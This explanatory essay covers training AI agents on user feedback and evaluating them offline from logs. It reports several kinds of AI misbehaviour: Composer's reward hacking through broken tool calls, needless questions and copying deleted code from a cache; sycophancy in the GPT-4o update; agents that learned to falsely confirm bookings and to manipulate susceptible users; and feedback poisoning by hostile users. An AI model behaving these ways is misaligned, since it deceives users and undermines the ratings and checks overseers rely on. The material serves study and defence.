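Peng and colleagues extracted about 186,000 labelled replies from WildChat and used them to train reward models, which predict how good a reply is. Their larger model scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers when style can mislead. Eight established reward models scored between 42% and 63%. On RewardBench, an older test, their larger model did worse than most of those eight. With the amount of data held fixed, reactions from more users produced better reward models, so variety among users seems to help.

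The same experiment shows that a few wrong labels can have a large effect. Users sometimes complained when a model correctly refused a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. Their smaller model rated the correct refusal higher in 28.5% of the relevant test pairs without this correction and in 90.4% with it. But the correction also lowered the model's accuracy on harmless requests from 97.0% to 72.0%, which suggests that it made the model rate refusals too highly.

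Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of users' complaints is useful for training. A stronger model rewrote replies that had drawn complaints, either using the complaint or starting again from the original request, and smaller models were trained on the rewrites. With WildChat data, the small model Mistral-7B scored 6.32 on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, when the rewrites used the complaints, and 5.77 when they were done from scratch. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it scored 31.8 with the complaints and 51.7 without them. Training on from-scratch rewrites of randomly chosen replies gave the highest WildBench score, 56.2. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to infer what users left unsaid, which can make it follow detailed instructions less closely.

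Kleine Buening and colleagues got mostly positive results, also from WildChat conversations, but they used different models and tests, so the two studies don't show which way of using a complaint is better. The researchers in both studies measured improvement with benchmarks and didn't ask the users whether the new replies would have solved their problems.

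## How can an agent earn better ratings while serving users worse?

Users' mistaken reactions do little harm to training if they are random, because a large enough batch averages them out. They do much more harm if users react well to a particular kind of bad work, because training then leads the agent to produce more of it.

### Random error and systematic error

Suppose 10% of the shop's customers press the wrong button by accident, whatever the agent did. If asking for a photo resolves 75% of cases and paying at once resolves 70%, the measured rates are 70% and 66%. The better action still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to 4, so the shop needs about 70% more conversations to detect it.

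Suppose the agent has two ways of closing a chat. In 80% of chats it says that it has requested the refund and that the payment could still fail. In the other 20% it warmly promises that the money is on its way, without checking the payment details. The plain closing leads to the right outcome 71% of the time, and 74% of customers press "solved". With the promise, the right outcome drops to 66%, but 84% press "solved". Across all chats, this gives the same figures for the shop as before, with 70% truly resolved and 76% measured as resolved.

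Training then shifts the agent towards the promise. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The ideal result of such training is

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) · e^(βr(s, a)),

where r is the reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards it. The promise earns 0.10 more reward on average than the plain closing, so training multiplies the odds of choosing it by e^(0.10β).

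| Pressure β | Chats that end with a promise | Customers who press "solved" | Truly resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 76% | 70% |
| 10 | 40% | 78% | 69% |
| 30 | 83% | 82% | 67% |

The same result holds for any unwanted behaviour. Let g be 1 if a reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Training changes the behaviour's frequency by

Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)],

with both quantities calculated under the original policy. The behaviour therefore spreads if it is more common among the replies that earn high rewards, even if most of its instances earn little. If the original policy almost never produces it, the covariance is close to zero and there is little to amplify.

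Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users even when they are wrong. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The team then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. On the questions where agreement scored better, choosing from more replies made the chosen reply more sycophantic. On the rest, it made the chosen reply more truthful, so the harm came from errors in the reward and not from optimisation itself.

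They also conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who asks the question rates the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer replies that agree with it. They haven't tested this, but the same situation arises in every product that learns from its own users.

### Over-optimisation

A reward signal can also be useful at first and harmful later. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the measured reward lowers the true reward.

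*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the standard experiment. It used one reward model as the "gold standard" in place of human judges, trained policies against an imperfect copy of it, and scored them on both. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose roughly with √K, where K is the KL divergence from that starting point, and later fell. A simple curve of this shape is a√K − bK, which peaks at a quarter of the divergence at which the gain returns to zero. Penalizing KL divergence didn't measurably improve the gold score a policy could reach at a given divergence, so it was no substitute for stopping training in time.

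Meta measured something similar with real users in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users of its Meta AI chatbot give a heart emoji to about one in a thousand replies. Meta trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then used it to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

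| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The most heavily optimised version also started saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished. In every 100,000 replies, it produced about 28 more hearts and about 2,100 more replies containing "bye".

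The 28% rise is well beyond chance, while the 9.7% rise has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%. The helpfulness score is also a proxy, because it comes from another reward model, trained on expert ratings. But the experiment shows that predicting the signal accurately isn't enough. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the rate of hearts predicted by Meta's reward model had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate, yet the model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

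The main change in the trained versions was a more cheerful tone. A change like this can come with more errors. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained for warmth gave wrong answers about 7.6 percentage points more often than the originals, and about 11 points more often when the user also stated a mistaken belief.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

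In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had trained it on feedback collected earlier and released it as one of five major updates since May 2024, rather than updating the model continually. Most of what is known about the training comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

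| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | Late at night, OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to limit the damage |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its full account |

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees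 with them.

The new reward could have had this effect with less than half of the total weight. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the primary reward and 0.5 higher on users' ratings. Training then favors the flattering reply if ratings make up more than about 29% of the total weight. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used. It called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report results for versions that left out individual changes, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

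Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written principles for its models discouraged it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was "slightly" off. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns because users had liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

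Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give more detail from interviews with over 40 current and former employees. Several candidate versions had reached the A/B test, and the winner was known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said that the team set up a discussion channel about sycophancy, whereas OpenAI's account says that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged the problem. Both accounts agree that OpenAI followed the test results despite testers' doubts.

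The return visits cast doubt on one of OpenAI's remedies. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. But if it measures long-term satisfaction by whether people return, HH would have passed that test too.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the previous version OpenAI restored, called GG and dating from late March, was also sycophantic, as the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. A test that compares each candidate only with the current baseline can miss this kind of drift, because each update may add too little sycophancy to notice.

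In its full account, OpenAI promised to:

- block a release over problems of behaviour, such as deception or sycophancy, even when the A/B results look good
- include sycophancy tests in its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a version first
- improve its offline tests and A/B experiments
- announce even small updates, along with their known limitations

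The first of these matters most, since someone had noticed the problem and lacked the authority to stop the release.

### Composer's two exploits

GPT-4o's training went wrong at least partly because users liked the wrong thing. Two problems Cursor had with Composer came instead from how its developers had turned events into rewards.

In the first case, Composer made broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded any example containing one. Cursor hasn't published its reward values, so the table uses invented values of +1 for success and −1 for failure. It also assumes a task that Composer completes 20% of the time.

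| Composer's action | Average reward at first | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the task with valid calls | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Makes a broken call | 0 (example discarded) | −1 |

A discarded example affects the update the same way as a reward of 0. Valid attempts at this task earn a negative reward on average, so each update makes them less likely and shifts some of their probability to broken calls. With these numbers, a broken call earns a higher average reward than a valid attempt on any task that Composer would complete less than half the time. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples, so that an attempt with any chance of success earns a higher average reward than a broken call.

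In the second exploit, Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which worked because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. The next table is based on a 30% chance that the user would accept the edit. The fix it shows is only one possibility, because Cursor hasn't said how it changed the reward.

| Composer's action | Average reward at first | With a possible fix |
|---|---|---|
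| Makes the risky edit | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Asks something the request already answers | 0 | −0.5 |
| Asks about a real ambiguity | 0 | 0 |

With only these rewards, Composer would still make any edit with more than a 50% chance of acceptance. Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in the real reward kept the incentive from reversing, so the share of responses with an edit fell steeply until they noticed and changed the formula. They couldn't penalise every question, because they wanted Composer to ask when a request was unclear. A fix like the one in the table needs a judge to decide which questions are necessary, and the agent could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes too.

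Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, also earns 0 when it suggests nothing, which in Tab's case is what the company wanted. A programmer can keep typing without a suggestion, but if Composer does nothing when asked to fix a bug, the bug remains.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live use gives a model more to exploit, because any stage between the user's action and the reward can contain a flaw. But they argue that it also makes exploits harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users have work to finish and will object, so each attempted exploit acts as a bug report. They add that raising the reward must produce a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but whether the reward does capture this is disputed.

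The GPT-4o case partly supports this argument. Some users complained publicly as soon as the update came out, and OpenAI acted within two days. But users had also favoured that version in the A/B test, and their ratings had helped to train it. The public complaints were not part of the training signal, so a system that learned only from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and return visits would have counted the update as a success. Users may also need many conversations to recognise flattery, since a single compliment is easy to enjoy.

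It isn't clear that users exposed Composer's exploits either. Jackson and colleagues say they caught the fall in edits through monitoring, but don't say how they found the broken calls. A programmer who gets a clarifying question can't tell that Composer has started asking everyone such questions.

Developers can also detect exploits in simulations. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor had an agent delete a feature from a working program, then rewarded Composer for rebuilding the feature so that the program's tests passed. In one case, Composer recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file instead of working it out. Cursor's monitoring tools caught this with no users involved.

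Users are therefore good at exposing failures they notice and dislike. A customer whose refund never arrives will probably complain eventually, but one who receives a refund they weren't owed almost certainly won't.

### Manipulation learned from feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on feedback could also teach a model to deceive and manipulate. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models rated its replies on the users' behalf, and the team trained the Llama model on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

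One of their four settings closely resembles the refund agent. A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip instead, so that the user would drop the request. In the other settings it learned to agree with extreme political views and to encourage people who were considering something harmful, such as taking drugs. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also developed harmful behaviour.

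The team then made most of the simulated users harder to manipulate. In conversations about personal problems, only 2% would reward the model for encouraging a harmful plan. The model learned to recognise that 2% from details in their background and treated everyone else properly. It lost no reward by doing this, because a policy can respond differently in different situations and earn the highest reward in each.

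This is hard to detect from averages. If 2% of the shop's customers were susceptible, mistreating all of them would affect 200 conversations a week but lower the true success rate by at most 2 points. A random check of 100 conversations would have a 13% chance of including none of those 200. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed much of the harm in Williams and colleagues' experiments. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original.

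Two countermeasures partly failed:

- Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.
- They also had a judge model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, and in the booking setting it stopped the false confirmations. But the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which the judge found harder to recognise.

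These results are evidence of what training on a flawed signal can produce, but they don't measure how often it happens in products. The researchers decided how the simulated users would rate each reply, and acknowledge that one of the settings was unrealistic. Most conversations lasted one or two exchanges. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was unstable and didn't make the behaviour noticeably worse.

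Later evidence from real users covers milder behaviour. In Meta's test, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be more emotionally involved. Meta didn't test whether the model singled out susceptible people. The assumption that a small minority is susceptible seems reasonable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, after replacing GPT-4o with a less flattering default model, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

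### Malicious feedback

Some real users might try to corrupt the model, unlike the simulated users in those experiments. If a product trains one shared model on everyone's feedback, they can affect other people.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a user who could only write prompts and vote on replies could change a model's later answers to all users. The changes included false facts, invented financial news and insecure programming habits, and they appeared even in conversations unlike the ones the attacker had rated. The models' scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check for lost skills would have missed the attack.

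The experiments used simulated logs, not a live product, and tested two models with about 7 billion parameters each. In the main tests, hostile feedback made up 10% of 2,000 training examples, a much larger share than one person could supply to a service with millions of users. Hillel and colleagues cite other research suggesting that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share. If so, a large service's size would protect it less than it seems to. This is still uncertain for systems that filter their feedback or limit how much each account can contribute.

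Honest feedback also offers little protection on rare subjects. Suppose 50 of the shop's 10,000 weekly conversations concern one unusual type of warranty. Twenty fake conversations about it would be 0.2% of the week's total but 29% of the agent's training data on that warranty. A cap on each customer's influence would help if the shop applied it to each subject separately, although someone with many accounts could get round it. For refunds, the shop's own payment records are a stronger defence because a customer's vote can't change them.

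## What must be logged, and what can the logs prove before release?

Ratings and payment records show how the baseline did with the customers it served. Before releasing a candidate, the shop wants to know how the candidate would have done with the same customers, but a log of requests and ratings isn't enough to work that out.

Suppose the log covers 1,000 regular customers and 1,000 new ones. Regulars press "solved" 90% of the time and new customers 70% of the time, whether or not the agent pays them at once. The baseline pays 25% of regulars at once and 5% of new customers. Of the 300 customers it pays at once, 260 press "solved", or 87%. Of the other 1,700 customers, 1,340 press it, or 79%. Paying at once looks 8 points better, although it has no effect on whether a customer presses "solved".

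Weighting by the propensities corrects this. Regulars had a 25% chance of immediate payment, so each one who got it stands for four regulars. New customers had a 5% chance, so each one who got it stands for 20. Dividing each click by its propensity and averaging over all 2,000 customers gives (225/0.25 + 35/0.05)/2,000 = 80%. The same calculation for the customers who weren't paid at once also gives 80%.

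### What each trace should record

In *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020) log the situation, action, reward and propensity for a single decision. An agent that writes text and uses tools needs a longer record.

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Version of the weights | Shows which policy produced the trace |
| Everything the model read, including its instructions and stored notes | The candidate needs the same input before anyone can calculate its probabilities |
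| Sampling settings, such as temperature | They change the probability of every token |
| Probability of each token and each choice of action | Gives the propensity |
| Tool calls and their results | Show what the agent knew at each step |
| Experiment arm | Separates customers whom the shop assigned to different versions |
| Raw reaction, and version of the reward code | Lets the shop recalculate old rewards after changing the formula |
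| Later outcome and its date, or "pending" | Keeps a refund that nobody has confirmed apart from one that worked |
| Discarded cases, with the reason | Stops a filter from inflating the results |

The last row matters because dropping failed conversations inflates the measured success rate. If 7,600 of 10,000 customers press "solved" and the pipeline drops 500 failed conversations because a tool crashed, that rate rises from 76% to 80%.

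The agent should log the propensity when it acts, because the shop may not be able to reconstruct it later. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) describes Microsoft's Decision Service, which records each decision as it happens and attaches the reward when it arrives. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) had to estimate propensities from the logs afterwards. Its estimates for the choice of tool were off by about 16 percentage points on average. An error of that size would turn a propensity of 5% into 21% and cut the action's weight from 20 to less than 5.

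Recalculating probabilities by running old text through the model again isn't a safe substitute for logging them either. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, did this for a copy of the policy that had produced the logs. Every weight should have been 1, but the weights varied so much that the logged replies carried only 26% of the information they should have.

A refund agent's logs are more useful if they record the choice of action separately from the wording. The agent could ask for a photo in thousands of ways, each with a tiny probability, but they all count as one action. Privacy rules and what customers agreed to determine how much of this record the shop may keep.

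### Reweighting old conversations

With propensities in the log, the shop can estimate J for a candidate that hasn't served anyone. Levine and colleagues write the probability of a trace τ as

p(τ) = P(s₁) · Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

where the P terms describe how customers and the order system behave. These terms are the same for the baseline π_b and the candidate π_c, so they cancel when we divide one version's probability by the other's. What remains is the trace's weight,

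w = Πₜ π_c(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ).

Multiplying the reward R by this weight converts an average over the baseline's traces into an average over the candidate's:

J(π_c) = Σ p_c(τ) R(τ) = Σ p_b(τ) · w · R(τ) = E_b[wR].

The importance-sampling estimate is the average of wR over the log. It needs no model of the customers, because their part has cancelled.

Take 1,000 broken-vase chats and look only at the first decision.

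| Action | Baseline | Candidate | Weight | Chats | "Solved" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a photo | 80% | 90% | 1.125 | 800 | 640 |
| Pay at once | 15% | 5% | 0.333 | 150 | 135 |
| Call a colleague | 5% | 5% | 1 | 50 | 30 |

The baseline's click rate is 805/1,000 = 80.5%. The estimate for the candidate is

(1.125 × 640 + 0.333 × 135 + 1 × 30)/1,000 = 79.5%.

### What long tasks cost

Weights average 1, but a few large ones can dominate the result, as in training on old logs. Landesberg and Narayan measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly n divided by the average squared weight. In the broken-vase example, the average squared weight is about 1.08, so the shop's effective sample size is about 93% of n.

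Longer tasks require many more logged conversations. If the squared weight averages 1.1 per step and the steps are independent, the squared weight for a whole 20-step conversation averages 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7, so 10,000 logged conversations have an effective sample size of about 1,490. At 50 steps the effective sample size is about 85, and at 100 steps it is less than one.

Treating every token as a separate choice makes this worse. An average squared weight of only 1.001 per token compounds to about 55 over the 4,000 tokens of a refund conversation.

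*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes a partial remedy that Adobe used for advertisements, which multiplies each click only by the ratios up to that point. This helps if rewards such as clicks arrive throughout the task, but not for a refund agent with one reward at the end. Another partial remedy is to cap the weights, as the health-coaching study did at 50, which limits the influence of any one conversation but biases the estimate. That study evaluated one turn at a time and made no claim about whole conversations.

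How much the logs can prove therefore depends heavily on how far the candidate has moved from the baseline. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that, after reinforcement learning, an agent's individual actions on command-line tasks were still plausible choices for the original model. Logs may be useful for small updates like these, especially if the candidate changes only one or two decisions. Wherever the two versions give an action the same probability, the ratio is 1 and leaves the weight of the logged run unchanged.

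### The doubly robust estimate

The shop can reduce the noise by predicting each reward first. Let q(s, a) be a model's prediction of the reward for action a in situation s. For a single decision, the doubly robust estimate is the average over the log of

Σₐ′ π_c(a′ | s) q(s, a′) + w · (r − q(s, a)).

The first part is the predicted reward under the candidate. The second uses the logged reward r to correct the prediction's errors. In the broken-vase example, suppose q is too low for asking for a photo, at 75%, but correct for the other two actions. The predicted rate for the candidate is 0.90 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 75%. But 640 customers who were asked for a photo pressed "solved", rather than the predicted 600. Weighting the extra 40 by 1.125 adds 4.5 points and brings the estimate to 79.5%, as before.

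"Doubly robust" means that the estimate is correct on average if either the propensities or the predictions are correct. Good predictions also make it less noisy, because the weights multiply small prediction errors instead of whole rewards. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2016) extends the method to long tasks by working backwards from the last step, using the estimate for the rest of the task in place of the later rewards. It also shows that even with perfect predictions, the estimate has high variance if the environment itself is unpredictable, and environments that include customers tend to be.

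Landesberg and Narayan tested these estimates on 4,961 chatbot prompts and five policies, using GPT-5's scores as a stand-in for the true outcome. Importance sampling ranked pairs of policies correctly only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance, and 47% after they smoothed the weights. The doubly robust estimate ranked 94.1% correctly. A simpler method that doesn't use propensities ranked 94.4% correctly. Each candidate wrote new replies to the logged prompts, and a cheap judge model, calibrated on a small set of trusted scores, rated them.

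### New replies to old messages

The simpler method works when the task ends with one reply. In a conversation, the candidate may ask a different question at step 3 from the one in the log, but the customer's next logged message still answers the original question.

In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how soon this happens. She interrupted a small model's coding attempts, rebuilt the working environment, and let another model continue. She also tested the switch in the opposite direction. When the switch came early, the new model's first action differed from the logged one about three quarters of the time. Only 3% to 8% of the logged situations after the switch still matched what happened.

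She also tested a shortcut that uses the second model's own logged attempt at a problem to predict the result of switching to that model. In five cases, the shortcut predicted success or the switch actually succeeded, and the prediction was wrong in all five. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of them. There were only five such cases because the models solved at most 3% of the problems, but the mismatch between the situations in the logged attempt and those after a switch doesn't depend on how good the models are.

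A developer can instead train a model of the environment on the logs and run the candidate in it. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) takes this approach, which also works when the logs don't include propensities. Like simulated customers, such a model can be biased, and Jiang and Li point out that this bias is hard to measure from the data it was trained on.

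### Actions the baseline never took

Importance sampling requires coverage, which means the baseline must have had some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. A deterministic baseline always takes the same action in the same situation, so it covers only its own choices. If it always asks for a photo, the log contains no customers whom it paid at once, and reweighting the log can't estimate the results of doing so.

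Suppose the candidate pays at once 5% of the time, the logs contain no immediate payments, and both actions would earn clicks from 80% of customers. Each logged chat then has a weight of 0.95, and the estimate is 0.95 × 80% = 76%, because the missing payments are counted as earning no clicks. Dividing by the sum of the weights, a common way to reduce noise, gives 80%. That is correct here, but the estimate would still be 80% if every immediate payment went to a fraudster.

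A high effective sample size doesn't rule this problem out. Smoothing raised Landesberg and Narayan's effective sample size from under 1% to over 80%, but importance sampling still failed. They attribute the failure to poor coverage. When two policies differed meaningfully, only 19% to 49% of the logged replies were typical of the candidate. They recommend at least 70% before relying on logs alone.

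Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely token, is a common but unreliable way to make an agent deterministic. When Gonuguntla restarted each model from the same point at temperature zero, one departed from its original actions in over 90% of cases and another in about half. This accidental variation is no substitute for coverage, because nobody knows how likely each action was.

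The shop has to create coverage on purpose by having the baseline choose at random between acceptable actions and logging the probability of each choice. It might give each of several reasonable questions at least a 5% chance, but it shouldn't pay suspected fraudsters at random to collect data. Small probabilities also widen the confidence bound. In the bound that Jagerman and colleagues use, one term is proportional to the largest possible reward divided by the smallest logged probability. With 10,000 decisions, a reward of at most 1 and a 95% confidence level, that term is 1.7 percentage points if the smallest probability is 5%, and 86 points if it is 0.1%.

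### Pessimism about untried actions

Lack of coverage also causes trouble when the shop uses the log to train a candidate. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the value of each action and choose the highest. If the baseline has never offered a voucher, an exchange or a free repair, the estimates for these are guesses, and the method tends to choose one that is too high. An agent learning live would try the action and correct its estimate, but the error remains when the log is fixed. Levine and colleagues give this as one reason that methods able to use off-policy data often fail on offline data alone.

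Pessimistic methods assume that an action with little data behind it is worth no more than the evidence supports, or they don't let the policy change there at all. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) gives the usual goal as

Pr(J(π_c) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ) > 1 − δ,

where ζ is the largest loss the developer will accept and δ is the permitted risk of a larger one. One algorithm sets a minimum count for each action in each situation, as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Below that count, the candidate keeps the baseline's probability. The rest of the probability goes to the best of the well-tested actions.

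With a minimum of 100 chats, the agent still calls a colleague only 5% of the time, because the broken-vase log has too few chats in which it did so. It pays at once the other 95% of the time, because that action earned the most clicks. Under this pessimistic rule, the shop avoids relying more on an untested action, but it also pays nearly everyone without a photo.

Simple counts also don't suit language agents, because two conversations are almost never identical and someone has to decide which ones to treat as the same situation. Still, a language agent can learn something from a fixed log. In *AgentBrew*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on one batch of raw traces from GitHub, Notion and a database system, giving more weight to the actions they judged informative. Accuracy rose by an average of 8.7 points, without further practice or an automatic check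 of whether each task had succeeded.

### Releasing only on a lower bound

A favourable estimate can be luck, so a careful developer asks how bad the candidate could plausibly be. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned this into a rule for release:

1. Put a fifth of the logged traces in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose one candidate.
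3. On the test set, calculate a lower bound on the candidate's average reward that holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. Release the candidate if the bound is at least as high as a chosen minimum. Otherwise report "No Solution Found" and keep the baseline.

If the minimum is the baseline's own average reward, the candidate replaces the baseline only when the lower bound on the gain is at least zero. The test set must be separate from the training data because a search over many policies will find some that do well on the training data by chance. Testing even two policies on the same data and releasing either one that passes can double the risk of error.

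Long tasks make the bound hard to pass. The table assumes 10,000 test conversations, a click rate of 76%, weights unrelated to clicks, and an average squared weight of 1.1 at each step where the versions differ.

| Steps that differ | Standard error of the gain | Smallest estimated gain that passes at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 points | 0.5 points |
| 20 | 2.1 points | 3.4 points |
| 50 | 9.4 points | 15.5 points |

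These figures also treat the estimate as normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues compare that approximation with a stricter bound that avoids it but needs more data. With the stricter bound, their method found a safe improvement after 900 attempts at Mountain Car, a standard control exercise. Across all versions, the method approved a worse policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on that exercise, below the 5% that δ allowed. It approved none in an advertising test using a large company's data.

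The guarantee covers one release at a time. The original paper gave 2δ as the upper limit on the chance of at least one bad release over k rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to kδ. At δ = 5% and Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, the limit reaches 100% after 20 updates, or about four days, so it no longer guarantees anything. To keep the total risk at 5% over a year of weekly updates, the shop would need a δ of about 0.1% for each update. The smallest gain that passes at 20 steps would then rise from 3.4 points to about 6.5.

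The calculation also assumes that next month's customers will behave like last month's. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are only approximate when this is false.

### Newer versions of the rule

Jagerman and colleagues also allow for uncertainty about the baseline, releasing a candidate only when its lower bound is above the baseline's upper bound. Once released, the candidate can try actions that the baseline avoided, so the log gradually covers more of them.

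An agent can improve on a single reward while getting worse on other measures. *SNPL* (2025) applies lower bounds to several measures at once, so the shop could require more resolved cases without more spending on refunds. The method deliberately adds some randomness when it narrows down the candidates, so it can use the same data to choose between them and to test them. If no candidate passes on every measure, the shop keeps the baseline.

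*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the caution case by case. Its method finds all the policies that did nearly as well as the best one and abstains where they disagree. Keeping the baseline's action in those cases makes this a method of safe improvement. The theory covers a choice between two actions, and its guarantees weaken quickly as the rarer action's propensity approaches zero.

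The method in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. There, the candidate generates N replies with the baseline model and sends the one that a scoring model rates highest. If a logged reply scores higher than a share F of the baseline's replies, its weight is N·Fᴺ⁻¹, ignoring ties. With N = 8, the median reply has a weight of about 0.06 and the best has a weight of 8. The developer can estimate F by generating more baseline replies.

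The method chooses the N with the highest lower bound on the gain and returns to a single reply if no bound is positive. On school mathematics problems, this led to fewer harmful choices than picking the N with the highest estimated gain. The guarantee holds for large samples, and the estimates become much less precise as N grows. The method is also designed for single replies, so it does not solve the problem of long conversations.

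### The guarantee covers the logged reward

All these bounds concern R, the number in the log. The candidate that ends 83% of its chats with a warm promise earns more clicks than the baseline but resolves fewer cases. With 10,000 logged conversations, its estimated gain in clicks is about 6 points and the 95% lower bound is about 4, so the rule approves the release.

Changing the reward can change which policy performs better. Theocharous and colleagues compare an advertisement that offers a discount immediately with a campaign that builds up to it over several visits. The immediate offer may get more clicks per visit while the campaign gets more clicks per visitor, so a lower bound on one measure doesn't guarantee performance on the other.

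The shop can use the bank's confirmation as the reward for traces old enough to have one, so that the bound applies to something much closer to the true outcome. It can also check whether its proxy signal still works for the candidate. Landesberg and Narayan compare the calibrated judge's scores with trusted scores on a small sample of the candidate's own replies. The judge passed this check for three of the policies they tested, but its scores were clearly too high for a deliberately unhelpful one. The refund agent's logs contain no such sample, because the shop can collect one only after the candidate has handled some real refunds.

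## Which user data may be kept and trained on?

Testing a candidate agent against old conversations requires a full log of what the original agent read and did, including customers' private details. Customers share these details to get a refund, but that doesn't necessarily mean the shop may keep them for a year or train on them.

### Four uses of one conversation

| Use | What the shop needs | Justification | When the need ends |
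|---|---|---|---|
| Serving the request | The order, the address and the photo | The customer asked for a refund | When the refund is settled |
| Auditing | The full trace | The shop has to explain payments and investigate fraud | When nobody can still dispute the payment |
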